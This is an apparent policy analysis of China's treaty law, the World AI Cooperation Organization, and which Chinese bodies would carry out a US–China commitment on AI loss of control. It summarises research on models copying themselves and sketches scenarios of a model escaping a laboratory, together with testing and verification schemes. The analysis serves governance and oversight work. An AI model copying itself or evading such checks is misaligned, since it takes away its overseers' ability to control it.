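360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa among the original signatories. The list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan or any member of the European Union, so even a strict safety duty in the treaty would not have applied to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google when the organisation began.

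China ratified the treaty less than four months after the signing, whereas the government has been planning an AI law since 2023. One likely reason is that governments settle a treaty's text before it reaches the Standing Committee, which mostly has to accept or refuse it rather than redraft it like a bill. This agreement also seems to require very little of Chinese companies, which gave ministries and industry less to dispute.

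### When an agreement needs the legislature

China's Constitution lets the State Council conclude treaties and agreements with other countries, but the NPC Standing Committee decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". The President then ratifies them in accordance with that decision. The Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, which dates from 1990, explains which agreements have to take this route:

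| Route | What it covers | Who decides in China |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification (批准) | Peace treaties and other political treaties; borders; extradition and judicial assistance; agreements that differ from Chinese statutes; agreements whose parties require ratification; other important agreements | NPC Standing Committee |
| Approval (核准) | Agreements outside the first group, if the State Council or the parties require approval | State Council |
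| Acceptance (接受) | Multilateral agreements with a clause allowing acceptance | State Council |
| Signature alone | Other agreements, including many that a ministry concludes in its own name | The State Council or the ministry |
| No treaty procedure | Joint statements and declarations that create no legal obligations | The leaders or officials who issue them |

AI is not on the list of subjects that require ratification, so an agreement does not need a vote by the Standing Committee just because it concerns AI. It would need one if it contradicted the Cybersecurity Law or required China to extradite people who steal model weights. China and another government could agree to exchange safety test results without a vote, unless they chose to require ratification or Beijing considered the agreement important enough to need it.

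A ministry may conclude an agreement in its own name on matters within its powers. It can decide to do so alone or after consulting the Foreign Ministry, and must later register the agreement with the Foreign Ministry. If the matter is important or falls partly within another department's powers, the State Council must decide. The State Council's Measures for the Administration of the Conclusion of Treaties, in force since January 2023, detail how ministries prepare and submit these agreements. Because AI falls within the powers of many ministries, a serious agreement on frontier AI would probably have to go to the State Council even if only one ministry signed it.

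It is less clear whether the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can sign agreements with foreign ministries. The 1990 law gives this power to government departments, so the doubt about whether a Party office can issue departmental rules applies here too. The safest solution would be for the Chinese government to sign the agreement and the CAC to carry it out.

The agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization went to China's legislature, though the reason is not obvious. It doesn't concern borders or extradition, and nothing published about it suggests a conflict with a Chinese statute. Russia accepted the agreement by government decree, without a parliamentary vote. Its prime minister signed the decree and told the Foreign Ministry to notify China, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). The agreement therefore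 seems to let each member use its own procedure, and a State Council decision might have been enough for China too.

The State Council most likely treated the treaty as an important agreement because China was founding and hosting an international organisation. In 2015 the Standing Committee had also ratified the agreement founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which is based in Beijing. Another possible reason is that host countries often exempt an organisation's staff from some taxes and lawsuits, and China requires a statute for the basic rules on taxation and the courts. Guo's remarks suggest that Beijing also wanted the diplomatic credit for ratifying first.

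A joint statement needs none of these steps if the governments do not intend to create legal obligations. The 1990 law covers any document that has the nature of a treaty or agreement, whatever its title. China joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety this way in November 2023, along with the United States, Britain and others. Officials can issue a joint statement within days, but another government cannot claim a breach of a treaty if China later ignores it. A joint statement also gives a Chinese regulator no new power over companies.

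### What the members have agreed to do

The published descriptions of the agreement are mostly about cooperation and development. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, the organisation should also promote international cooperation and global governance and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". A laboratory could not work out from these descriptions which tests to run or when to stop training a model.

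The other members' accounts are a little more concrete. According to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026), the Russian government lists the organisation's main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together, and encouraging open-source development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, gives the same list. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) mentions exchanges of technology, coordination of national strategies, and joint research and education. Guo said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South.

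Kazakhstan's summary, published before the signing, comes closest to addressing frontier safety. It says members will develop common approaches to the governance, standardisation and safe development of AI, for civilian purposes only (Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* (2026)). The approach to safe development could one day include tests for deception or self-replication, but members would still have to agree on them. The civilian limit probably excludes military systems from the organisation's work, although people could lose control of those too.

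None of these accounts mentions a duty to test frontier models, limit what they may do, or notify other members of an incident. Governments are unlikely to have all left out such a duty, so the agreement probably contains none. Its firm duties more likely concern the organisation itself, such as how members make decisions and fund its work.

The organisation could still become useful for safety through its work on standards. For example, members could agree on a method for testing whether a model copies itself to another computer, and China's standards committees could then adopt it. But an international standard can be voluntary, as many Chinese national standards are, and the organisation might prefer to focus on making products compatible. The functions published so far fit a development and standards body much better than the main channel for AI safety governance that Geopolitechs predicted.

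The World Internet Conference report on frontier AI found particularly clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders and in joint exercises. It recommends that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that others can compare and review the results, and that they find ways to verify whether everyone keeps their safety commitments. A stronger treaty with these duties would need to say who may inspect a laboratory and what information a government must share. The public summaries of the Shanghai agreement address neither question.

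The exact date the agreement takes effect is also unclear. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 for both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, so it may have confused the two.

### How a treaty duty reaches a Chinese company

A treaty binds China as a state. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, a government must perform its treaties in good faith and cannot use its own laws to excuse a failure to do so. If China promised to prevent dangerous AI experiments, other members could complain when it failed to pass the necessary rules. But they could not sue a developer such as DeepSeek in a Chinese court just because China had broken its promise.

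China's Constitution does not say where treaties rank among domestic laws or whether courts must apply them directly. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to take appropriate measures to carry out its treaties but leaves the choice of measures open. Some statutes are more specific. In foreign-related civil cases, the Civil Procedure Law gives priority to treaty provisions that differ from the statute, unless China has made a reservation. The Personal Information Protection Law lets treaties set conditions for sending personal information abroad. China has no general AI law, so no similar clause covers the training or testing of AI models.

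The Standing Committee's vote arguably gives a treaty the force of a statute, since the same body passes most statutes and Chinese courts apply some treaties directly in civil and commercial cases. This argument is strongest for precise rules, such as when a seller must deliver goods. A court would have little to apply in a promise to make AI safe and fair, because such a promise sets no specific duties for a particular company and no consequences for inaction.

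In the November vote, the legislature ratified the agreement by a separate decision. Xinhua reports that the President signed orders promulgating the laws adopted that day and the decision amending fifteen others, but it lists no order for the agreement. This is normal for a treaty and doesn't weaken China's commitment to other countries. However, it means the legislature did not turn the agreement into an AI statute with duties and penalties for companies.

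If the members later agreed that every government must have frontier models tested before release, the CAC would want to make this a rule for Chinese developers. But its rules can add to companies' duties only on the basis of higher domestic law, and the Legislation Law does not list treaties as a separate basis. The CAC could cite the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law alongside the treaty, but that article is so vague that asking the State Council for a decision would be the stronger choice.

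China could not keep a promise to license the training of the largest models, or to make unlicensed training a crime, through a CAC rule alone. It might at first need no new domestic law to notify other governments of an accident its officials already knew about, but they would need a new reporting rule to learn about near misses inside a laboratory.

China's rules on dangerous chemicals show how a domestic regulation can help carry out a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, China must declare certain chemicals to an international organisation and accept inspections. A 1995 State Council regulation requires companies that make, sell or use these chemicals to report to the authorities, submit to checks and get special permission for the most dangerous chemicals. The government can therefore collect the information it must declare and stop a company that refuses to cooperate. A serious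 international commitment on frontier AI would need a similar regulation, although officials would find it much harder to define a dangerous model than to list a chemical.

### Which ministry is responsible

The Foreign Ministry has handled almost all the public work on the organisation so far. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for the Chinese government, and an assistant minister, Liu Bin, met representatives of the countries that signed on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The 1990 law also puts the ministry in charge of treaty affairs under the State Council. China is the treaty's depositary, so the ministry most likely also keeps the official text and receives the other members' notices of ratification or acceptance.

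Several other members sent officials who handle technology at home. Russia's digital development minister signed, as did Togo's minister for digital transformation and Brunei's minister for transport and communications. China sent its foreign minister, which suggests that Beijing saw the founding of the organisation mainly as diplomacy, though a host government might send its foreign minister to such a ceremony anyway.

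The official announcements do not name a ministry to carry out the organisation's technical work in China. The Foreign Ministry can represent China in the organisation, but it does not write AI standards or inspect laboratories. Standards work would probably go to the Standardization Administration and its committees, including TC260, and open-source projects fit the industry ministry best. The CAC would be the natural choice for work on public AI services or security incidents. If the organisation asked its members to test unreleased models, the State Council would first have to decide which of these bodies should do it.

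## Who would carry out a US–China commitment on loss of control

The two officials who have led China's AI talks with the United States come from diplomacy and trade, and neither runs an agency that regulates AI companies. If China promised the United States to guard against loss of control, the negotiators would have to rely on bodies that can write rules and inspect laboratories to carry out the promise. The government has not said publicly which bodies would do this.

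### Who has spoken for China

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department represented the United States. The Chinese delegation reportedly also included officials from the planning commission (NDRC), the science and industry ministries, the CAC and the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Most of the civilian bodies that might one day carry out a commitment therefore took part. The talks produced no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their technology sector.

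On 16 November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement created no legal obligations and covered only that one decision. No AI company had to do anything differently, and the CAC had nothing to implement, because nuclear weapons belong to the armed forces.

Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI and economic matters with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesman called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The Chinese version of his remarks, carried by the business news site 每经网, describes He Lifeng and Bessent as the two sides' "respective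 leads" (各自牵头人). The phrase might refer only to the trade talks, but He Lifeng is the best-documented Chinese lead on AI. Until 2023 he ran the NDRC, one of the agencies that would be involved.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The two governments describe its results differently:

| | Chinese account | US account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China–US AI dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue |
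| Subject | AI-related risks and benefits | Risks and benefits of "super intelligence" |
| Next meeting | "Next round" in November | By November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents | A channel to help de-escalate serious incidents |

The Chinese account comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported the American name and deadline in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Greek technology site InfoCom adds that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

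Chinese ministries also differed over where the dialogue belongs. The Commerce Ministry said follow-up work would continue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred instead to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, the name used for the Geneva talks, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. The two descriptions are compatible, since the Foreign Ministry speaks for China on all diplomacy. But a foreign official with a question about an escaped model could not tell from them which ministry to call.

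### Whether the November round took place

Bessent set out an agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier named uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible topic, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). A Chinese state media account had suggested standards for classifying and grading AI risks, as Lianhe Zaobao reported in October. These topics fit together because two governments that want to warn each other about serious incidents need to agree on which incidents count as serious.

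Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech comparison of the two accounts, notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Beijing has therefore not publicly confirmed the agreement Bessent described. Xi's words could also apply to civilian models, but they state a shared aim and do not require laboratories to do anything.

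The leaders' conversation was probably not the promised round of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin still described the next round as due in November. The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing the session under the trade mechanism. No public report of the session seems to have appeared by early December, so it may have happened quietly or been delayed. The same site said the two sides had agreed only to meet again in the fourth quarter, so a December session would still be on time.

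At the Commerce Ministry's briefing on 19 November, a reporter asked the spokesman about trade. According to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*, he described the first meeting of the new trade council and plans for an agricultural working group, and did not mention AI. Because the question was about trade, his answer doesn't settle who would carry out a commitment on loss of control.

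### Who would negotiate, decide, write the rule and inspect

One body rarely does all of this work in China. The likely division for a commitment on frontier AI looks like this:

| Job | Most likely body | Other bodies with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | He Lifeng's trade team, with the Foreign Ministry | Commerce Ministry, NDRC |
| Deciding | The Party's top leadership, with formal approval by the State Council | Party commissions on foreign affairs, cyberspace, science and national security |
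| Writing the domestic rule | The CAC and the industry ministry | Science and public security ministries, NDRC |
| Inspecting companies | The CAC for public services and incidents, the industry ministry for research | Police, provincial governments |

He Lifeng has the stronger claim to negotiate with Washington. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China and says he had met He Lifeng to create a dialogue in which each country can notify the other of AI threats. The Foreign Ministry still matters for the legal text and for AI talks with everyone else. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, and he agreed with his Dutch counterpart to support international governance of military AI, according to the Egyptian news site elbalad.news. If Washington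 moved AI from the Treasury to another department, Beijing might well change its negotiator too.

Neither Wang nor He could make a large commitment alone, because both sit on the Politburo but not on its Standing Committee. Xi and Trump reached the September agreement themselves, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should prepare for AI emergencies. The Party's science commission also approved the 2023 ethics rules before the ministries issued them. A promise to let another country learn about failures inside Chinese laboratories would be much more sensitive than those rules, so ministers would surely want Xi's approval first. The State Council would then formally approve the text.

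The CAC serves as the office of the commission above it, which gives the agency a direct route to the leadership in an emergency. The commission could also settle disputes between ministries over who writes the rule. But it has no special claim to diplomacy or weapons, and the Party's National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, would probably want a say in both.

Several agencies can claim the job of writing the domestic rule to carry out the commitment. The CAC has led the joint rules on generative AI and companion chatbots, and it guides the committee that writes the relevant technical standards. The industry ministry leads ethics review of AI, which can cover models that developers never offer to the public. The science ministry helps draw up the list of AI projects that need outside review, but it has much less contact with commercial AI services than the other two.

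The NDRC's role is less clear. Before the Geneva talks, US officials said they expected to face it and the Foreign Ministry. In November 2026 an NDRC official promised faster work on legislation to supervise models from development to operation. The NDRC could coordinate a general policy and keep testing from disrupting the government's plans for the industry. But it has no obvious staff for examining a model's behaviour, and its work in economic planning gives it little experience of inspecting software companies.

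China's security bodies have worked with the United States on similar problems before. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed on a dialogue about cybercrime and a hotline for problems with each other's requests for help. Under the agreement, the Chinese side would include the ministries of public security, state security and justice, and the CAC under its Chinese name, the State Internet Information Office. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers would raise many of the same questions, such as who was behind it and how to stop it. The police could investigate, while the Ministry of State Security would want to check what China told Washington.

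Police can also enter places that internet regulators know less well. A 2018 Ministry of Public Security rule authorised officers to inspect the network security of internet companies and data centres, on site or remotely. They could use it to check whether a laboratory protects its computers, but the rule does not cover testing a model for dangerous abilities.

### An invented agreement

Suppose China and the United States promise that developers will test every frontier model for autonomous replication (also called self-replication) before use, and that each government will report any loss-of-control incident to the other within 72 hours.

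| Stage | Test before use | Report within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A Chinese representative signs for the government | Same signature |
| Ratification | Probably unnecessary unless the governments want it | More likely, if the duty conflicts with secrecy or data laws |
| Domestic instrument | State Council regulation, plus a technical standard | Joint rule led by the CAC at first, a State Council regulation for larger fines |
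| First recipient in government | Industry ministry or CAC | Provincial cyberspace office |
| Enforcement | Fines, and an order not to use the model | Fines for late or missing reports |

If both presidents want only a political promise, a joint statement is enough. For a binding agreement, the ministries first settle a Chinese position and the State Council approves the text. Wang Yi could then sign for the government without written authority because he is foreign minister, but He Lifeng, a vice premier, would need that authority.

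The NPC Standing Committee would have to vote if the text differed from Chinese statutes, and the reporting duty is more likely to cause such a conflict than the testing duty. An article that let each government withhold state secrets would probably remove the conflict and the need for a vote, but it would also let either government withhold the incidents that the other most wanted to know about.

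To turn the testing duty into a rule, Chinese regulators would have to define three vague terms. They could define a "frontier model" by the computing power used to train it. The first version of the CAC-backed safety framework suggested this approach but gave no figure. They could define "use" as public release, any work inside the company, or the first time the model gets access to tools. They would also have to specify what counts as a "test".

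The United States and China could sign the same wording and then apply tests of very different difficulty. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had copied themselves, one from Meta in 50 percent of trials and one from Alibaba in 90 percent. The models ran inside software that let them use a computer, and a trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running on that computer. A stricter test would require the model to find a computer elsewhere, pay for it or break into it, move its files there and survive attempts to delete them. A model that can copy itself in the easier test may be nowhere near able to do all this.

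TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, could write the test into a standard. The CAC could then cite the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law to issue a joint rule requiring developers to run the test and report the result. The legal basis would be open to dispute and the fines would be small, but the rule might be ready within months.

Deciding what happens when a model fails the test is harder. A rule that forbids a company to use any model until officials have accepted its test results would effectively create a licence, which requires a State Council regulation. That regulation could also set serious fines and state openly which agency decides. A CAC rule would be a reasonable first step for this half of the agreement, but a poor permanent solution.

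The reporting half of the commitment could start from rules that already exist. If engineers in Hangzhou discovered a copy of their model running on a rented server abroad, and the event counted as a cybersecurity incident above the lowest level, the company would have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. That would leave 68 hours for officials to check the facts, decide what is secret, get approval from the leadership and warn Washington. The technical work could easily fit into that time. The approval is most likely to be late, because no official will want to admit to the United States on their own authority that a Chinese model has escaped.

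If the model tried to copy itself and a firewall stopped it, no network would be harmed. The company would probably have no duty to tell anyone, and the Chinese government could not report an incident it didn't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

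Chan's threshold would be easier to agree on and would produce fewer false alarms, but it would miss the failed escape, which might be the best warning before a hospital is hit. A compromise could require urgent notice of actual harm and a later, less detailed exchange about near misses.

The agreement would also have to say when the 72 hours begin. If they begin when the government learns of the incident, the deadline never starts while a company hides it, and China is not in breach. If they begin when the company first notices, China could be in breach because one manager was too frightened to report it. That risk would give Beijing much more reason to write a strict domestic rule, but it would probably also make Beijing resist the second version.

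Some influential Chinese experts would support such a rule. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, proposed regulating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions to target systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, says both men opposed American calls to slow AI development. They only advise the government, but their position suggests that Beijing could accept testing and reporting duties more easily than a limit on how fast its companies build models.

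### Internal models, military systems and secrets

Internal models would be the easiest to leave out by accident. In November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Testing before release was also on Bessent's agenda. But a test before release could still come after months of internal use. The invented agreement says "before use" for that reason, but Chinese drafters accustomed to regulating public services might easily read that as "before launch".

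Even a test before internal use may come too late, because a model that learns to operate computers during training could try to copy itself before developers consider it finished. Developers would also have to test early versions during training and keep them isolated while doing so. An ethics committee might ask for this when it approves the project, but there is no agreed test for it to require.

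The CAC's rules do not apply to the armed forces. The Central Military Commission makes regulations for them, and the Data Security Law also leaves military data to the commission. The commission would therefore need to issue its own order if the agreement covered military models. A private company that develops a model for the army falls between the two systems, and it could tell civilian inspectors that the project is secret.

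Existing military channels between the two countries would probably carry a warning about a military system. Defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a maritime working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters, and that work on a memorandum about preventing accidents had been slow. These talks deal with ships and aircraft, whose behaviour each side can see, whereas a warning that a piece of software is acting on its own would work only if the other side believed the officer who gave it.

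Secrecy could also weaken reports from ordinary companies. A useful warning to Washington would need to cover when the incident began, what the model did, which network addresses it used and how to block it, but not the model's weights or how the company trained it. Even so, reporting that a model broke out of a well-protected laboratory also reveals how capable the model is. If Chinese officials classify that fact, nobody may lawfully pass it on without permission. The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, so a laboratory could not simply send its logs to the FBI.

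Triolo thinks an incident channel could be useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two governments could agree in advance on a short standard form, limited to the facts needed to contain an incident. Officials would then argue about secrecy once, while drafting the form, instead of during an emergency.

### The case for the CAC and the case against

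The CAC could start sooner than any other Chinese body. It knows which companies offer public AI services because they have filed with it. It can summon managers, demand explanations of a model's training and receive incident reports within hours. TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, give it technical help. CNCERT already works with emergency teams in other countries on ordinary cyberattacks, so it would be a sensible technical contact for the incident channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements had not specified who would staff that channel or what would happen after an alert.

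The CAC's Party status makes its legal position awkward but would be an advantage in an emergency, because the CAC could skip layers of approval that an ordinary regulator might need. Large companies are also unlikely to ignore a call from the CAC, which fined DiDi 8 billion yuan.

However, the CAC has spent most of its existence controlling what people read and say online. Its filing procedure checks whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers, which requires different skills from monitoring whether a model tries to escape. Officials who must also remove political content and fight online fraud may treat a strange laboratory result as a distant problem. The CAC's experts have described such results in detail in the latest safety framework, but the agency hasn't required any company to test for them.

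The CAC also regulates research only indirectly. A developer with no public service has little reason to deal with it, and the 2023 measures probably exempt unreleased models even at companies that offer public services. The CAC's secrecy would also be a problem for a foreign partner. It never published its full decision on DiDi, so American officials could reasonably doubt that they would see the evidence behind a finding that a model was safe.

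The industry ministry would do better on research because it has a role in ethics review, but it is also responsible for making the industry grow. Wei Wei, who heads the ministry's science and technology department, recently reported that China's AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan and promised more support for advanced chips, algorithms and new kinds of AI (TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*). The same department published the official explanation of the ethics rules in April. Officials who promise the industry more support would find it awkward to stop its most advanced project.

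For the hypothetical agreement, the best arrangement would probably put the CAC in charge of incident reports and the industry ministry in charge of testing before use, under a State Council regulation that gives both access to unreleased models. Neither should rely entirely on developers' own tests. An outside technical institute could repeat some of them, with the police available if a company refused entry. More likely, though, the CAC would publish a draft in its own name and several ministries would sign the final version, leaving each department to carry out inspections "within its responsibilities". That would be quick, but some laboratories could end up with no department inspecting them.

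### What Washington could check

The United States could easily check whether China had issued a rule, since binding rules on companies are normally public. It could also see from the text whether the rule covers internal models, how large the fines are and who receives the reports. These details would reveal a good deal about how seriously Beijing took the agreement, but they would not show whether inspectors had ever visited a laboratory.

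Tests are harder to check. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American researchers could run the replication test themselves and compare the results with a Chinese report. This would not show whether the developer had tested the model before using it internally. The company could partly solve this by recording a digital fingerprint of the model when it runs the test and giving it to both governments. If the company later releases the model, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and see whether it matches. But even a small change to the model produces a different fingerprint, so the company would have to record a new one after every update. Outsiders also could not check the fingerprint of a model that the company never releases.

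Governments could also use satellites to find large data centres, and use each one's power supply to estimate roughly how much computing it can do. This might expose a very large project that China had not declared, but it would not show which model was running there or whether anybody had tested it.

Incidents that cross the border are the easiest to check because they leave evidence abroad, while an incident that stays inside a Chinese laboratory does not. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American company, the victim might trace the attack and ask why no warning came. The 2015 cyber agreement worked partly in this way. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that it was seeing fewer break-ins by Chinese groups, though the decline had begun before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. Both could rely on evidence from the victims' computers,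 without entering a Chinese office.

The military understanding from Shenzhen would be even harder to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or how much human participation would be enough. A weapon that requires an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the requirement.

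Inspections would give much better evidence, but both countries have reasons to refuse them. Chinese officials would suspect American inspectors of looking for trade secrets and military projects, and American laboratories would fear the same from Chinese inspectors. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, neither country will let foreign inspectors into a frontier laboratory soon.

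The two governments could begin with exercises that require them to disclose little. They could run the same replication test on an open model, compare the scores and find out why they differ. Each could also send the other unannounced practice alerts through the incident channel and time the reply. Neither exercise would prove that a laboratory reports its failures honestly, but a practice alert would show whether someone in Beijing has the authority to answer within 72 hours.
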